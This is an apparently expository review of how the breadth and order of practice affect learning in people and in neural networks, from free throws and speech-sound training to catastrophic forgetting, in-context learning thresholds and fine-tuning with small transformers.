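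The second experiment repeated this with eight female university players and gave partial credit for near misses. The players scored 74.9 percent at the foul line, against a predicted 68.4. When the researchers covered the floor to hide the court's markings, the players scored 76.7 percent against a predicted 66.9, so the markings do not explain the advantage. Nine recreational players showed no advantage at the foul line, scoring 28.8 percent against a predicted 28.0. The university players also showed no advantage there when they took jump shots, which players practice from all over the court (75.4 against 74.5).

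Keetch calls the free throw an *especial skill*, meaning a single skill that massive practice has raised above the rest of its class. The gain did not spread to the nearest distances tested. In a later experiment, players shot better from the foul line than from spots to the left or right that were also 15 feet from the basket, although the force they needed was the same. Keetch concluded that the advantage depends on the view of the basket from the foul line, not on having learned a particular force.

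This is a good example of depth helping when the test is exactly the practiced situation, but most of the skilled players' lead was not specific to that situation. The skilled women led the recreational players by about 46 percentage points at the foul line. Shooting from the other distances predicted 40 of those points, leaving only about 6 that were specific to the line. Nobody assigned these players their years of training, so much of the broader lead may have come from jump shots and other practice, or from natural ability. The experiments therefore show that players can have a local gain in addition to a general skill, but they leave open whether practice at one spot produced the general skill or held it back.

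### Learning speech sounds from many voices

Varied practice became standard in training people to hear foreign speech sounds because of two small studies from the early 1990s. Japanese speakers often find it hard to hear the difference between the English sounds *r* and *l*. Logan, Lively and Pisoni (1991) trained Japanese listeners on pairs of words that differ only in this sound. Their 1993 follow-up suggested that listeners had to hear several talkers in training to understand new ones. This is plausible because someone who hears only one talker cannot tell which features belong to the sound and which to that person's voice.

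*Does high variability training improve the learning of non-native phoneme contrasts* (Brekelmans and colleagues, 2022) repeated the original comparison with 166 listeners. Listeners improved after training with either one talker or several. The evidence on whether several talkers helped them understand new voices was ambiguous, so the researchers concluded that any benefit is much smaller than previously thought. A 2021 meta-analysis by Zhang, Cheng and Zhang found a small, statistically reliable benefit of multiple talkers, but the lower end of its confidence interval was only 0.08 standard deviations.

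Two talkers may already give a listener most of the benefit of variety. Nagle, Bruun and Zárate-Sández (2025), in *Comparing lower and higher variability multi-talker perceptual training*, tested this with English-speaking students learning to distinguish Spanish *b* from *p*. In each 120-trial session, one group heard 40 recordings by two talkers three times each, and the other heard 60 recordings by six talkers twice each. Among students who completed all six sessions, both groups improved more than a control group, and neither did reliably better than the other. This was true for new talkers, new words and a new pair of sounds, *d* and *t*.

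The design suits the question well because the number of trials is fixed, so more breadth means less repetition. But it could easily have missed a small difference, because only 41 students in one group and 35 in the other finished every session, and 57 percent of the students in the analysis, including the control group, had scored above 90 percent before training.

Average results can also hide opposite effects in different learners. Perrachione and colleagues (2011) tested how well English speakers could hear Mandarin tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish many Chinese words, and then taught them invented words that differed only in tone. According to *The effects of high versus low talker variability and individual aptitude*, learners heard either one speaker or four and matched each word to one of three pictures. Learners who had done poorly on the initial test struggled when the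 speaker changed from trial to trial.

*Individual aptitude in Mandarin lexical tone perception predicts effectiveness of high-variability training* reports a similar split among Dutch listeners who trained on longer, naturally spoken words. High-variability training gave no overall benefit, but it helped listeners with good tone perception and hindered those with poor tone perception.

Breadth may not have caused this harm. Nagle and colleagues point out that the weaker learners in the 2011 study did better when they heard all of one speaker's words before moving to the next. They still heard four speakers, so their difficulty seems to have come largely from switching between speakers.

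### Practice that never repeats

Differential learning, a method from German sports science dating from 1999, takes variety to an extreme. Learners avoid repeating a movement exactly and get no correction of their technique. A shot-putter, for example, might change something about every throw. The method is meant to let learners discover movements that suit their own bodies.

Tassignon, Verschueren and colleagues (2021), in *An Exploratory Meta-Analytic Review on the Empirical Evidence of Differential Learning*, collected 31 experiments with about 900 participants. Those who trained with differential learning improved 0.26 standard deviations more than comparison groups right after training, and 0.61 more in the 12 experiments that tested people again later. Taken at face value, these results would strongly support varied practice.

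The reviewers are cautious about this result. They rated the risk of bias as high in most of the studies, many of which were small and came from a single research group. Nearly 80 percent of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Two shot-put experiments had very similar designs, yet the effect in one was 10.5 times as large as in the other right after training, and 27 times as large later. The reviewers also found signs that some results had not been published.

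Another problem is that most of the comparison groups repeated a movement while a coach corrected them, whereas the differential learners got no correction, so the feedback could explain the difference in results. Comparisons with other kinds of varied practice would help, but the review found only one or two comparisons with each kind. In a field hockey study, differential learning and a mixed practice schedule gave almost the same results. In a goalkeeping task, differential learners were ahead by 0.98 standard deviations immediately after training, but by 0.13 an hour later. These results give little evidence that extreme variety works better than ordinary variety.

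Tassignon and colleagues also could not include tests of transfer, because too few studies tested a movement other than the practiced one, even though preparing people for unforeseen situations is one of the method's stated aims.

### Conditions under which variation hurts

Few of these studies show outright harm, and none varied all the conditions that might explain it. The evidence for each condition is uneven:

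- **Too little practice in each situation.** In the first two speed experiments, the varied groups were still behind at the end of training, and they did worse on new bands. The only varied group that had caught up was the one in the third experiment that trained on slow bands, and it told the bands apart better than its constant counterpart. The cursor study in the previous section fits too, since its several-routes group caught up during training and then transferred well. This is a pattern across studies, and no experiment here varied total practice to test it.
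- **A test close to what the constant group practiced.** At the foul line the test matched years of practice exactly, and two samples of eight skilled players showed the advantage. In the speed experiments, the constant group practiced only the trained band nearest to the new ones. That evidence comes from a single paper. Kerr and Booth's children are a counterexample, because the varied groups won at the constant groups' own distance.
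- **A learner with low starting ability.** Two studies support this, both with Mandarin tones. The evidence that switching between speakers was responsible comes from only one of them.
- **A difficult task.** Variation hurt some learners of unfamiliar tones, while the easier Spanish contrast showed no difference between two talkers and six. The tasks differed in many other ways, and no study here changed difficulty while holding the rest constant.
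- **Too wide a spread.** This rests on the PeerJ experiment alone, where the widest spread brought no extra benefit but no significant harm either.

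## The order of practice in people and in networks

Two learners can practice the same situations equally often but in a different order. In *blocked order*, a learner finishes one task before starting the next. In *mixed order*, the learner alternates among tasks, usually at random. The weaker Mandarin learners did better in blocked order, when they heard the same four speakers one at a time. Alternating among tasks disturbs performance on each of them during practice, an effect psychologists call *contextual interference*, but people often remember the tasks better afterwards.

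### Slower practice, better memory

Lee and Simon (2004), in *Contextual interference*, describe a card-sorting experiment that Pyle published in 1919. People sorted decks of 150 cards into 30 numbered compartments, which were arranged in one of two layouts. One group used one layout for 15 days and then the other for 15, while a second group switched layouts every other day. The group that practiced in blocks was faster almost throughout, so Pyle advised forming one habit before starting on the other. But Pyle judged learning by performance during practice, which may be a poor measure of how much people will retain.

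Shea and Morgan (1979) also tested people after practice. When one of three colored lights came on, participants had to pick up a tennis ball, knock over three of six barriers and put the ball back as quickly as possible. The task had three versions, each with different barriers to knock over, and everyone practiced each version 18 times. The blocked group did all 18 trials of one version before moving on to the next. The mixed group got the versions in random order, with three of each in every nine trials and never more than two of the same in a row. Half of each group took a memory test 10 minutes after practice, and the other half took it 10 days after.

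The blocked group improved faster during practice, but the mixed group was faster on the tests at both delays. The mixed group also did better on new versions of the task, most clearly on the most complex one, according to the abstract of Shea and Morgan's original paper, *Contextual interference effects*. Lee and Simon report that the mixed group's memory advantage appeared whether the test was blocked or mixed, while Shea and Morgan claim it in their abstract specifically for tests under changed conditions of interference. This difference matters because the blocked group had never practiced constant switching, which could have made a mixed test harder for them however well they remembered the task.

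Shea and Morgan's graph also made blocked practice look smoother than it was, because it plotted the average of each version's first three trials, then of the next three, and so on. When Lee and Simon replotted a similar experiment in the order people had done the trials, the blocked group slowed markedly at trials 19 and 37, when they started a new version. Learners can misjudge their progress too. In research by Simon and Bjork, people who practiced in blocks overestimated how well they would do on a later test.

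### Comparing tasks and rebuilding plans

Shea and Morgan proposed that mixed practice helps because it lets people compare the tasks. Someone who has two versions in mind at once notices how they differ and forms a more distinctive memory of each, while repeating one version 18 times gives little reason to keep track of what sets it apart.

Lee and Magill proposed another mechanism in the 1980s. Before moving, a person prepares a plan and holds it in working memory. Switching to another version of the task pushes that plan out, so the person has to rebuild it the next time, as they would on a later test. Over the 54 trials in Shea and Morgan's design, a blocked learner needed to build a plan only three times, while a mixed learner had to build one at least 27 times.

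Some evidence suggests that mixed practice helps because people compare the tasks. Wright gave people different mental exercises between blocked trials, and only those who compared the current pattern with another one remembered more than the rest. But deliberate comparison is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Contextual Interference Effect in Motor Skill Learning*, Schorn, Lu and Knowlton had people practice three eight-item sequences and tested them the next day. Mixed order helped retention even among those who could recall less of the sequences when asked. Lee and Simon think comparing plans and rebuilding them may both play a part, since a person who has just rebuilt one plan can compare it with the previous one.

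### The size of the effect

*Contextual Interference* (Brady, 2004) combined memory and transfer tests from 61 studies. *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and Solarská, 2024) analyzed only transfer tests given more than 24 hours after practice, from 34 studies with 1,421 participants. The table gives average effects in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the newer analysis. Positive numbers mean that people did better after practicing in mixed order.

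| Studies | Brady | Czyż and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.38 | 0.55 (0.25 to 0.86) |
| Laboratory | 0.57 | 0.75 (0.26 to 1.25) |
| Applied, such as sports lessons | 0.19 | 0.34 (−0.02 to 0.69) |
| Adults | 0.50 | 0.54 (0.16 to 0.92) |
| Children and adolescents | about 0.10 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.53) |
| Older adults | not analyzed | 1.28 (−0.34 to 2.90) |

Practicing in mixed order clearly helps in the laboratory. The evidence that it helps in applied settings is weak, and the newer estimate drops to 0.11 without two extreme results. The difference between laboratory and applied settings is also uncertain, because the newer analysis found no significant effect of moderators (p = 0.25). Age is hard to separate from setting because all of Brady's effects for younger learners came from the field, although adults in the field still averaged 0.35. The estimate for older adults is large, but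 its interval includes zero, so it is poor evidence that they benefit most.

The effects also vary widely around the averages. In the newer analysis, about 86 percent of the variation reflects real differences between effects. The true effects average 0.55, with a standard deviation of about 0.94. If they follow a bell curve, about 28 percent favor blocked order. Lee and Simon wrote that reliable advantages for blocked practice appear rarely, if ever, but many studies were too small to detect one. Brady calculated that the average study had a 43 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4.

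Ammar, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Contextual Interference*, argue that Czyż's team overestimates the benefit of mixed practice. They name six applied studies missing from the team's meta-analyses of memory and transfer, and most of these studies found little or no benefit. However, they cite only two of the six as finding no benefit for transfer. They also object that the team did not check whether groups started equally skilled. Unequal starting skill adds noise, but it would inflate the average benefit only if the mixed-practice groups tended to start ahead.

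Neither side is neutral, because Ammar and colleagues are answering Czyż's criticism of their own meta-analyses, which found too little evidence to recommend mixed practice in sport. Both sides agree that the studies are weak. Czyż and colleagues rated none of the studies they analysed as strong and only two as moderate.

### Experiments that change breadth as well

The two teams also disagree about what counts as a test of order. Ammar and colleagues include a 2006 experiment by Memmert in which one group practiced various shots from various places and the other repeated a single shot from one place. Czyż's team excluded it because the second group's practice was constant, not blocked. Czyż's team was right to exclude it for the purpose of isolating order, because Memmert's groups also differed in breadth.

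Research on breadth has the reverse problem, because varied practice usually involves more switching too. As noted earlier, adults benefited reliably from varied practice only when its order was random. Lee and Simon report that practicing several variations in blocked order was usually no better than practicing one. Variety may therefore help only when the variations are mixed, at least for movement skills. Shea and Morgan's result is not evidence that adding a fourth version of their task would help, since both of their groups practiced three.

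### When blocked order helps people and hurts networks

Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, gave people and neural networks the same problem. Participants chose which trees to plant in two virtual gardens. In one garden, a tree's growth depended on how leafy it was, and in the other on how branchy it was. Participants had to learn this from their rewards.

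About 200 people took part, and each made 200 training decisions per garden. One group switched gardens only once, another switched every 20 trials, a third switched every 2 trials, and a fourth got the gardens in random order. Everyone then judged new trees, with the gardens in random order and no feedback.

The group that had switched only once did best, beating the random-order group by 0.47 standard deviations. It was ahead even on trials where the garden had just changed, although it had almost no practice at switching. The errors suggest that blocked training helped people keep the two rules apart better, while people who had mixed training more often applied one compromise rule to both gardens, based on leafiness and branchiness together.

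This advantage seems to depend on the task. In a second experiment, both rules combined leafiness and branchiness in ways that are hard to put into words, and the four groups scored about the same. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, Menghi, Vigano' and colleagues (2025) trained people on a spatial and a conceptual task. When the tasks were mixed, people performed worse if the task structures were similar than if they were different.

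The networks showed the opposite pattern from the people in the first experiment. They quickly reached top scores in both gardens with mixed training, but their performance fell to chance after each switch when training was blocked.

### Why later blocks overwrite earlier ones

A network keeps everything it has learned in one set of adjustable values, its weights. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* explains that weights that solve a new task may no longer solve the old one. Machine-learning researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

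A very small network is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the network multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. It should answer 1 to an input from task A and −1 to an input from task B. Let *c* measure the overlap between the two inputs, from 0 for none to 1 for identical, and let each update fully correct the error on the current example. Correcting B then also moves the answer to A:

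change in the answer to A = c × correction made on B

If c = 0.8, then after training on A the network answers 1 to A, which is right, and 0.8 to B, because the inputs are similar. Training on B then has to lower the answer to B from 0.8 to −1, a change of −1.8. This moves the answer to A by 0.8 × −1.8 = −1.44, from 1 to −0.44. More examples of B will not restore the answer to A, because the network has no error left to correct on B.

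In mixed order, the next example of A reveals the error. Each further round of one example of A and one of B reduces the error on A to c², or 64 percent, of its previous value. After ten examples of each task, the error on A is about 0.03 for the mixed network and 1.44 for the blocked network. The blocked network does worse, even though some weights fit both tasks, because an update calculated from B alone contains no information about A.

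Lee and Simon describe a 1992 simulation by Horak that showed the same effect. After mixed training, a network did well on all three patterns it had learned, but after blocked training it did better on the later ones than on the earlier ones. Some researchers think later blocks also weaken what people learned in earlier ones, which would help explain Shea and Morgan's result, but the evidence is inconsistent.

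According to the formula, the network forgets nothing if the inputs do not overlap or if B needs no correction. Reducing overlap does help in practice. Flesch and colleagues first trained a network to represent trees by leafiness and branchiness, without any gardens, and it then forgot less under blocked training, though it still forgot some. The later *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* adds a second learning rule that helps keep the tasks separate. With this addition, a network trained in blocks learned both tasks accurately, whereas an ordinary network treated the first task as if it were the second.

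### Forgetting in people

People and networks differ less than the garden experiment suggests. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, taught roughly 300 people where plants grow on a circular dial in summer and winter. Each plant's winter position was its summer position rotated by a fixed angle, such as 120 degrees clockwise. Participants then learned a second set of plants, for which the rotation was the same or differed by 30 or 180 degrees, before returning to the first set.

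People adapted to the second set better when its rotation was similar to the old one. But when they returned to the first plants, they were more likely to apply the new rotation by mistake after a 30-degree change than after a 180-degree change. The pattern was more extreme in networks, which completely overwrote the old rule after the small change and kept it intact after the large one. They reused the same internal representation for similar rotations and formed a separate one for the opposite rotation, which in effect reduced *c* to zero.

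Among people whose rotation had changed by 30 degrees, nearly half applied the new rule to the old plants. They had also been better than the others at inferring the winter position of a plant they never received winter feedback on (accuracy of 0.81 against 0.69). Forgetting and generalization therefore both seem to come from a tendency to treat different cases as instances of one rule. Everyone in this study learned in blocked order, so the results show that people can overwrite earlier learning, but not whether mixed practice would have prevented it.

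### Learning from a prompt and learning in the weights

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The order of the examples can affect this *in-context learning* differently from training. *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) adapts a task in which people learn where colored animals belong on a grid. Color determines one coordinate and the kind of animal determines the other. The learner sees 9 of the 25 combinations and must infer the other 16. In blocked order, all the animals of one color appear together, as do all the colors of one animal.

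The older language models GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 placed new combinations more accurately after seeing the examples in blocked order, as people had in the original study. Both did poorly when the researchers rotated the grid so that no simple rule applied. Small networks that learned by changing their weights did better in mixed order whether or not there was a simple rule, because in blocked order they forgot the earlier blocks. The researchers did not fine-tune the two language models because they considered it too expensive, so all their evidence about weight training comes from small networks.

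The preference for blocked examples in a prompt is not built into networks either. The small networks acquired it because the researchers had first trained them on many blocked tasks. Russin and colleagues speculate that the language models acquired it from human writing, where related examples tend to appear together.

When a small network could learn both in context and by changing its weights, success in context left few errors to drive weight changes. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in people and AI, with harder tasks more likely to be remembered. Examples that a model handles easily in context may therefore change its weights little.

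These results make it risky to apply advice about the order of human practice to fine-tuning. Mixing drills and shuffling training data are much the same, but a coach mixes drills so that the player keeps rebuilding plans, and an engineer shuffles data to keep new updates from overwriting old ones. The blocked order that helped people keep two rules apart would have made a network forget.

### Order in larger models

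Forgetting in a large model can be partly temporary. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) fine-tuned an image-and-text model on five tasks in succession. After a counting task, the model's average score on tasks outside the training set fell from 0.76 to 0.63. After the next task, which did not train those abilities either, it recovered to 0.74. Much of the knowledge had evidently become hard to access but had not been erased.

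*The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) reports that, with the amount of data from each source fixed, reordering the training stages made no difference beyond noise unless the data contradicted themselves. That fits the formula, because a later stage that agrees with an earlier one has little to correct. But the experiments used a single coherent domain, and alignment data may be less consistent. If one stage rewards blunt honesty and another rewards tact, their order could well matter.

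A developer comparing the 1,000-dilemma training set with the 10-dilemma set should therefore shuffle both. After shuffling, consecutive examples come from different dilemmas about 90 percent of the time in the 10-dilemma set and every time in the 1,000-dilemma set, so the model switches dilemmas almost as often in both. If the developer instead trained on the 10 dilemmas one after another, the model might do badly because it had forgotten the early ones, and the developer could wrongly blame a lack of breadth.

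## How the number and spread of tasks decide what a network learns

Shuffling deals with order but doesn't explain what breadth itself does to a network. Researchers have studied this most precisely in small networks trained from scratch on artificial problems, where they can count the tasks, set how far apart they are and calculate the best possible answer to each one. A task in these experiments corresponds to a training situation.

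### The standard experiment

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do linear regression. Each task is a list of eight coefficients. To make a prompt, the researchers pick a task and draw up to 16 random inputs of eight numbers each. To get the answer for an input, they multiply each number by its coefficient, add up the results and add some noise. The network receives the inputs and answers in sequence and must predict each answer from its input and the pairs before it. It isn't given the coefficients, so it has to infer them from those pairs.

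The training set contained *N* tasks, fixed in advance, and every prompt had new inputs and noise. *N* is the breadth of training, and the number of prompts per task is the depth. The main runs used 128 million prompts for every value of *N*, so doubling the number of tasks halved the depth. The researchers then tested the network on new tasks drawn from the same bell-curve distribution as the training tasks.

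### Two solutions that differ on new tasks

A network can do well in training in two quite different ways. The *memorizing solution* stores the *N* training tasks and averages their coefficients, giving more weight to tasks that fit the prompt:

estimate = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to e^(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here *wᵢ* is the weight vector of stored task *i*, *Eᵢ* is the sum of its squared errors on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This resembles the similarity model of human throwing, in which stored throws also count less when they match the new case less closely.

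The *general solution* works out the coefficients from the prompt alone, using a standard method called ridge regression:

estimate = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

*X* holds the inputs, *y* holds the answers, and *I* is the identity matrix. With a single coefficient, the formula is Σxy / (Σx² + σ²), which includes none of the training tasks.

Suppose each task has one coefficient, a slope, and the network trained on only two tasks, with slopes of 1 and −1. With σ² = 0.25, the two solutions give these estimates:

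| True slope | Examples in the prompt (x, y) | Memorizing solution | General solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trained) | (1, 1) | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 2 (new) | (1, 2) | 1.000 | 1.60 |
| 2 (new) | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 1.000 | 1.90 |

On the trained task, the memorizing solution identifies the slope almost exactly from one example. On the new task, its estimate can't reach the true slope of 2 because it is a weighted average of the stored slopes, 1 and −1. Further examples only put more weight on 1, the nearest stored slope.

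### The 2023 threshold

When Raventós and colleagues trained a network on up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like the memorizing solution, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved toward the general solution, eventually matching ridge regression on tasks it had never seen. This was surprising because the memorizing solution still had the lower training error, so the network was not fully minimizing the error it was trained to minimize.

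The researchers also varied depth alone, by training on two or four times as many prompts without adding tasks. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra prompts pushed the network toward memorizing and made it worse on new tasks. Above the threshold, they brought it closer to ridge regression. Extra examples of the same situations can therefore do harm when there are too few tasks, whereas in the averaging formula from the first section they could be nearly useless but never harmful.

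The threshold depends on the setup. It roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, which is slow growth given how quickly the space of possible tasks expands. A smaller network had a threshold of only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also lowered the threshold, though overall performance got worse.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) similarly trades depth for breadth at a smaller scale. It divides 1.2 million prompts among 24 to 192 tasks, so depth falls from 50,000 prompts per task to 6,250. Adding tasks narrowed the performance gap between trained and new tasks in both kinds of learner tested, but one kind became less accurate on trained tasks as it improved on new ones.

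### Fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why a network would learn a general solution even when memorizing the tasks would give lower training error. The paper assumes that networks start with a bias toward simple solutions and leave them only as evidence builds against them. The memorizing solution becomes more complex with each added task because it has to store them all, while the general solution remains one short rule.

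In slightly simplified notation, their account gives the odds that the network memorizes after *T* training steps:

log odds of memorizing = γ × T^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing solution's training error is, and ΔC is how much larger its complexity penalty is. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence accumulates. The network switches from generalizing to memorizing when the two terms are equal, at

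T = (ΔC / (γ × ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

More tasks raise ΔC, since there is more to store. They also tend to lower ΔL, because a large enough collection of stored tasks gives nearly the same predictions as the general rule. With made-up values of γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔC = 10, the switch to memorizing comes at 10,000 steps. If adding tasks doubles ΔC and halves ΔL, it comes at 160,000 steps. More tasks therefore delay memorizing more than proportionally, but it can still happen with longer training.

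Wurgaft and colleagues tested the account on regression, a classification problem and guessing the mix of colored balls in an urn. They measured complexity by compressing the code and data each solution needs, and fitted three constants in each setting. In regression, the resulting predictions matched the networks' own with an average R² of 0.97. The fitted complexity penalty was smaller in wider networks, which memorized more. The complexity measure is probably the weakest part, because a solution that compresses well on a computer isn't necessarily easy for a transformer to implement. The researchers list this as a crucial limitation.

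### Whether generalization lasts

Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for four times as long and saw no return to memorizing when the number of tasks was above the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this, because their networks drifted slowly toward memorizing even with many tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces both patterns in a simplified model, where error on new data rises during training when tasks are few and falls steadily when they are many.

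In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before, and found evidence for two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the first, the network memorized the chains without ever learning the best general rule. Above it, the network learned that rule but later lost it, and the rule lasted longer the more chains there were. The researchers extrapolate to a second threshold, above which the network would keep the rule indefinitely because it can no longer store the chains reliably.

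Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, argue instead that the loss is inevitable as the training data grow, unless something limits the network or its training. In their setup, each topic is a fixed set of word probabilities, and the network predicts the next word of a document from a topic it must infer. The amount of text needed to learn the general rule, which is to count the words so far and add one to each count, does not depend on the number of topics. Specialized knowledge of the topics emerges once

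training words per topic > size of the vocabulary

This condition is on depth, the number of words per topic. Suppose the vocabulary has 64 words and the training text has a million. With 500 topics, each gets 2,000 words, about 31 times the vocabulary, and the network should specialize. With 40,000 topics, each gets 25 words, and the network should still be using the general rule. Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers, and the results closely matched these predictions.

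Much of the disagreement concerns limits that no real training run reaches. Cagnetta and Christensen consider a learner with enough capacity for every topic and ever more data, while Gibson and colleagues' network apparently runs out of capacity. When training is finite, more tasks prolong the period in which the general rule holds, whoever is right about the eventual outcome.

### Number and spread varied separately

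In all of these experiments, the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by training on only one region of the task space.

Each of their tasks was a weight vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, or a point on a sphere. Training tasks came from a cap around one pole. At a spread of 15 degrees, every training task lay within 15 degrees of the pole, and a spread of 180 degrees covered the whole sphere. The researchers then tested the network on tasks from narrow bands at increasing distances from the pole, as far as the opposite side.

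Networks trained at spreads below about 120 degrees did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained at about 120 degrees or more did about equally well everywhere, including regions that training had left out. Every prompt used a freshly drawn task, so each network saw about 7.4 million different tasks, but even that many did not produce full generalization when the cap was too narrow.

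In a further experiment, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, covering every combination of 12 spreads from 15 to 180 degrees and 10 task numbers from 4 to 2,048. The total number of prompts was the same for each. The results fell into three regimes:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | New tasks outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few for the spread | poor | poor |
| Many, narrow spread | good | poor |
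| Many, wide spread | good | good |

The boundaries between regimes were partly diagonal, so the effect of the tasks' spread depends on how many there are. Four tasks scattered over the whole sphere leave large gaps, and a network trained on them did poorly even close to the pole.

### Why many similar tasks were not enough

If every training task lies within 15 degrees of the pole, the network can start from the pole's coefficients and use the prompt only for small corrections. Always guessing the pole gives a squared error in the coefficients of at most 2 − 2 × cos 15° ≈ 0.07. For a task on the far side of the sphere, the same guess gives an error of nearly 4.

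More tasks inside the cap make it harder to memorize each one, but none of them contradicts the assumption that tasks lie in the cap. That assumption is also useful because three examples cannot determine ten unknown coefficients, and knowing roughly where the coefficients lie supplies some of the missing information. On short prompts inside their own caps, networks trained at spreads of up to about 90 degrees did better than ordinary least squares, the general rule for data without noise. Training therefore favors the specialized solution as long as the cap is narrow, and only tasks further from the pole raise its error.

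This explains why spread matters, but not why the transition comes at about 120 degrees. Goddard and colleagues found it at about the same angle in three and ten dimensions, although a 120-degree cap contains 75 percent of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94 percent in ten. Near-complete coverage therefore doesn't seem to explain the angle, though it does make the success outside the cap in ten dimensions less impressive than it first sounds. Making the network deeper did not move the transition, but noise in the answers moved it to about 135 degrees. In nonlinear problems, it came at about 60 or 135 degrees depending on how the researchers sampled the tasks, so 120 degrees is not a general threshold.

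*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) varies spread differently, by changing how often unusual tasks appear in training. When they appeared more often, models did better on distant tasks and worse on typical ones. A developer who widens the training set at a fixed budget may therefore lose some performance in the most common situations.

### Directions that training never used

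*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of which new tasks a network can handle. It analyzes a simplified transformer trained on tasks from several *subspaces*. Each subspace is a set of weight vectors built from a few basic directions. For example, tasks in one subspace might use only the first and second coefficients, and tasks in another only the third and fourth.

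With long enough prompts, the trained model can solve any task that combines directions from training, even if no training task combined them. A task that mixes the first and third coefficients causes no difficulty. If the test tasks tilt by an angle θ into directions that training never used, the expected squared error is

error = q × sin²θ + σ²

where *q* is the number of directions used in training. With q = 10 and no noise, a tilt of 30 degrees gives an error of 2.5 and a tilt of 90 degrees gives 10, the same as always predicting zero. The model has learned that the unused directions never affect the answer, so it ignores them however clearly the prompt shows otherwise. Kwon and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small version of GPT-2, an early language-model design.

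They suggest that this accounts for out-of-distribution success in general, including Goddard and colleagues' results, but it can't explain the 120-degree transition. Even a 15-degree cap contains tasks that tilt slightly in every direction, so combinations of them span the whole space. By the theory's criterion, a network trained on that cap should succeed everywhere, but it did not. Training tasks that cover every direction at least slightly therefore seem necessary for success, but not sufficient. The simplified transformer probably cannot represent the specialized solution that Goddard and colleagues' networks found.

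The theory also predicts that diverse tasks can speed up learning when they share some structure. The network learns the shared directions first and then learns the others quickly. At the best amount of overlap, this shortens the slowest phase of training by about 17 percent, and with no overlap there is no gain. In people, by contrast, variety tends to slow early learning. However, Kwon and colleagues compare two ways of covering the same directions, whereas the human studies mostly compare wide with narrow coverage.

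### Related tasks and the practice each one gets

In regression experiments, every task is the same kind of problem with different numbers. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used different kinds of tasks, such as adding whole numbers, comparing them and reversing their digits. They trained small transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks for 20,000 steps each, then fine-tuned every network on 20 examples of a new task. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so this test is closer to alignment fine-tuning than learning from a prompt is.

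The clearest results came from the predecessor task, in which the network has to subtract one from a number:

| Training before the 20 examples | Accuracy on predecessor |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 tasks | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks | 72% |
| 8 tasks, with successor removed | 17% |
| 16 tasks | 21% |
| 16 tasks, with twice the training | 36% |

The large improvement from 4 tasks to 8 seems to come mostly from the successor task (adding one), which only the larger set includes, rather than from breadth. Without that task, most of the improvement disappears. Meng and colleagues note that removing a task also changes how much practice the others get. But the remaining seven get more practice, so a lack of practice on them is unlikely to explain the drop.

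The set of 16 tasks includes both successor and subtraction, but still gave much worse results than the set of 8. Each task got half as many training examples, and accuracy on addition, one of the trained tasks, fell from 86 to 35 percent. Doubling the training gave each task as much practice as in the 8-task set and recovered about 15 of the 51 percentage points lost on predecessor. Less practice per task therefore explains part of the loss, as it may in the human speed experiments. The rest could come from interference between tasks or from the particular tasks added. The sizes of these effects are rough estimates because each condition had only three training runs.

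Other new tasks benefited much less. After training on 8 tasks and 20 examples of the new one, accuracy was 8 percent on modular addition, under 1 percent on least common multiples and zero on sorting. In a second set of tasks, about properties of permutations, accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 17 percent with 1 training task to 34 percent with 16. But a network with no pretraining also reached 34 percent when fine-tuned at a higher learning rate. The pretrained network was 12 points more accurate than the untrained one when both used the lower rate, and 3 points more accurate when both used the higher rate.

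### From small networks to large language models

These results are hard to apply to large pretrained models for several reasons, the most basic being that nobody knows how to count tasks in ordinary text. Raventós and colleagues know that a training set holds 16,384 tasks because they generated them, and Goddard and colleagues can measure the angle between two tasks. There is no agreed way to measure the angle between a dilemma about a hidden diagnosis and one about a falsified invoice, so a developer cannot check whether a training set is past a threshold.

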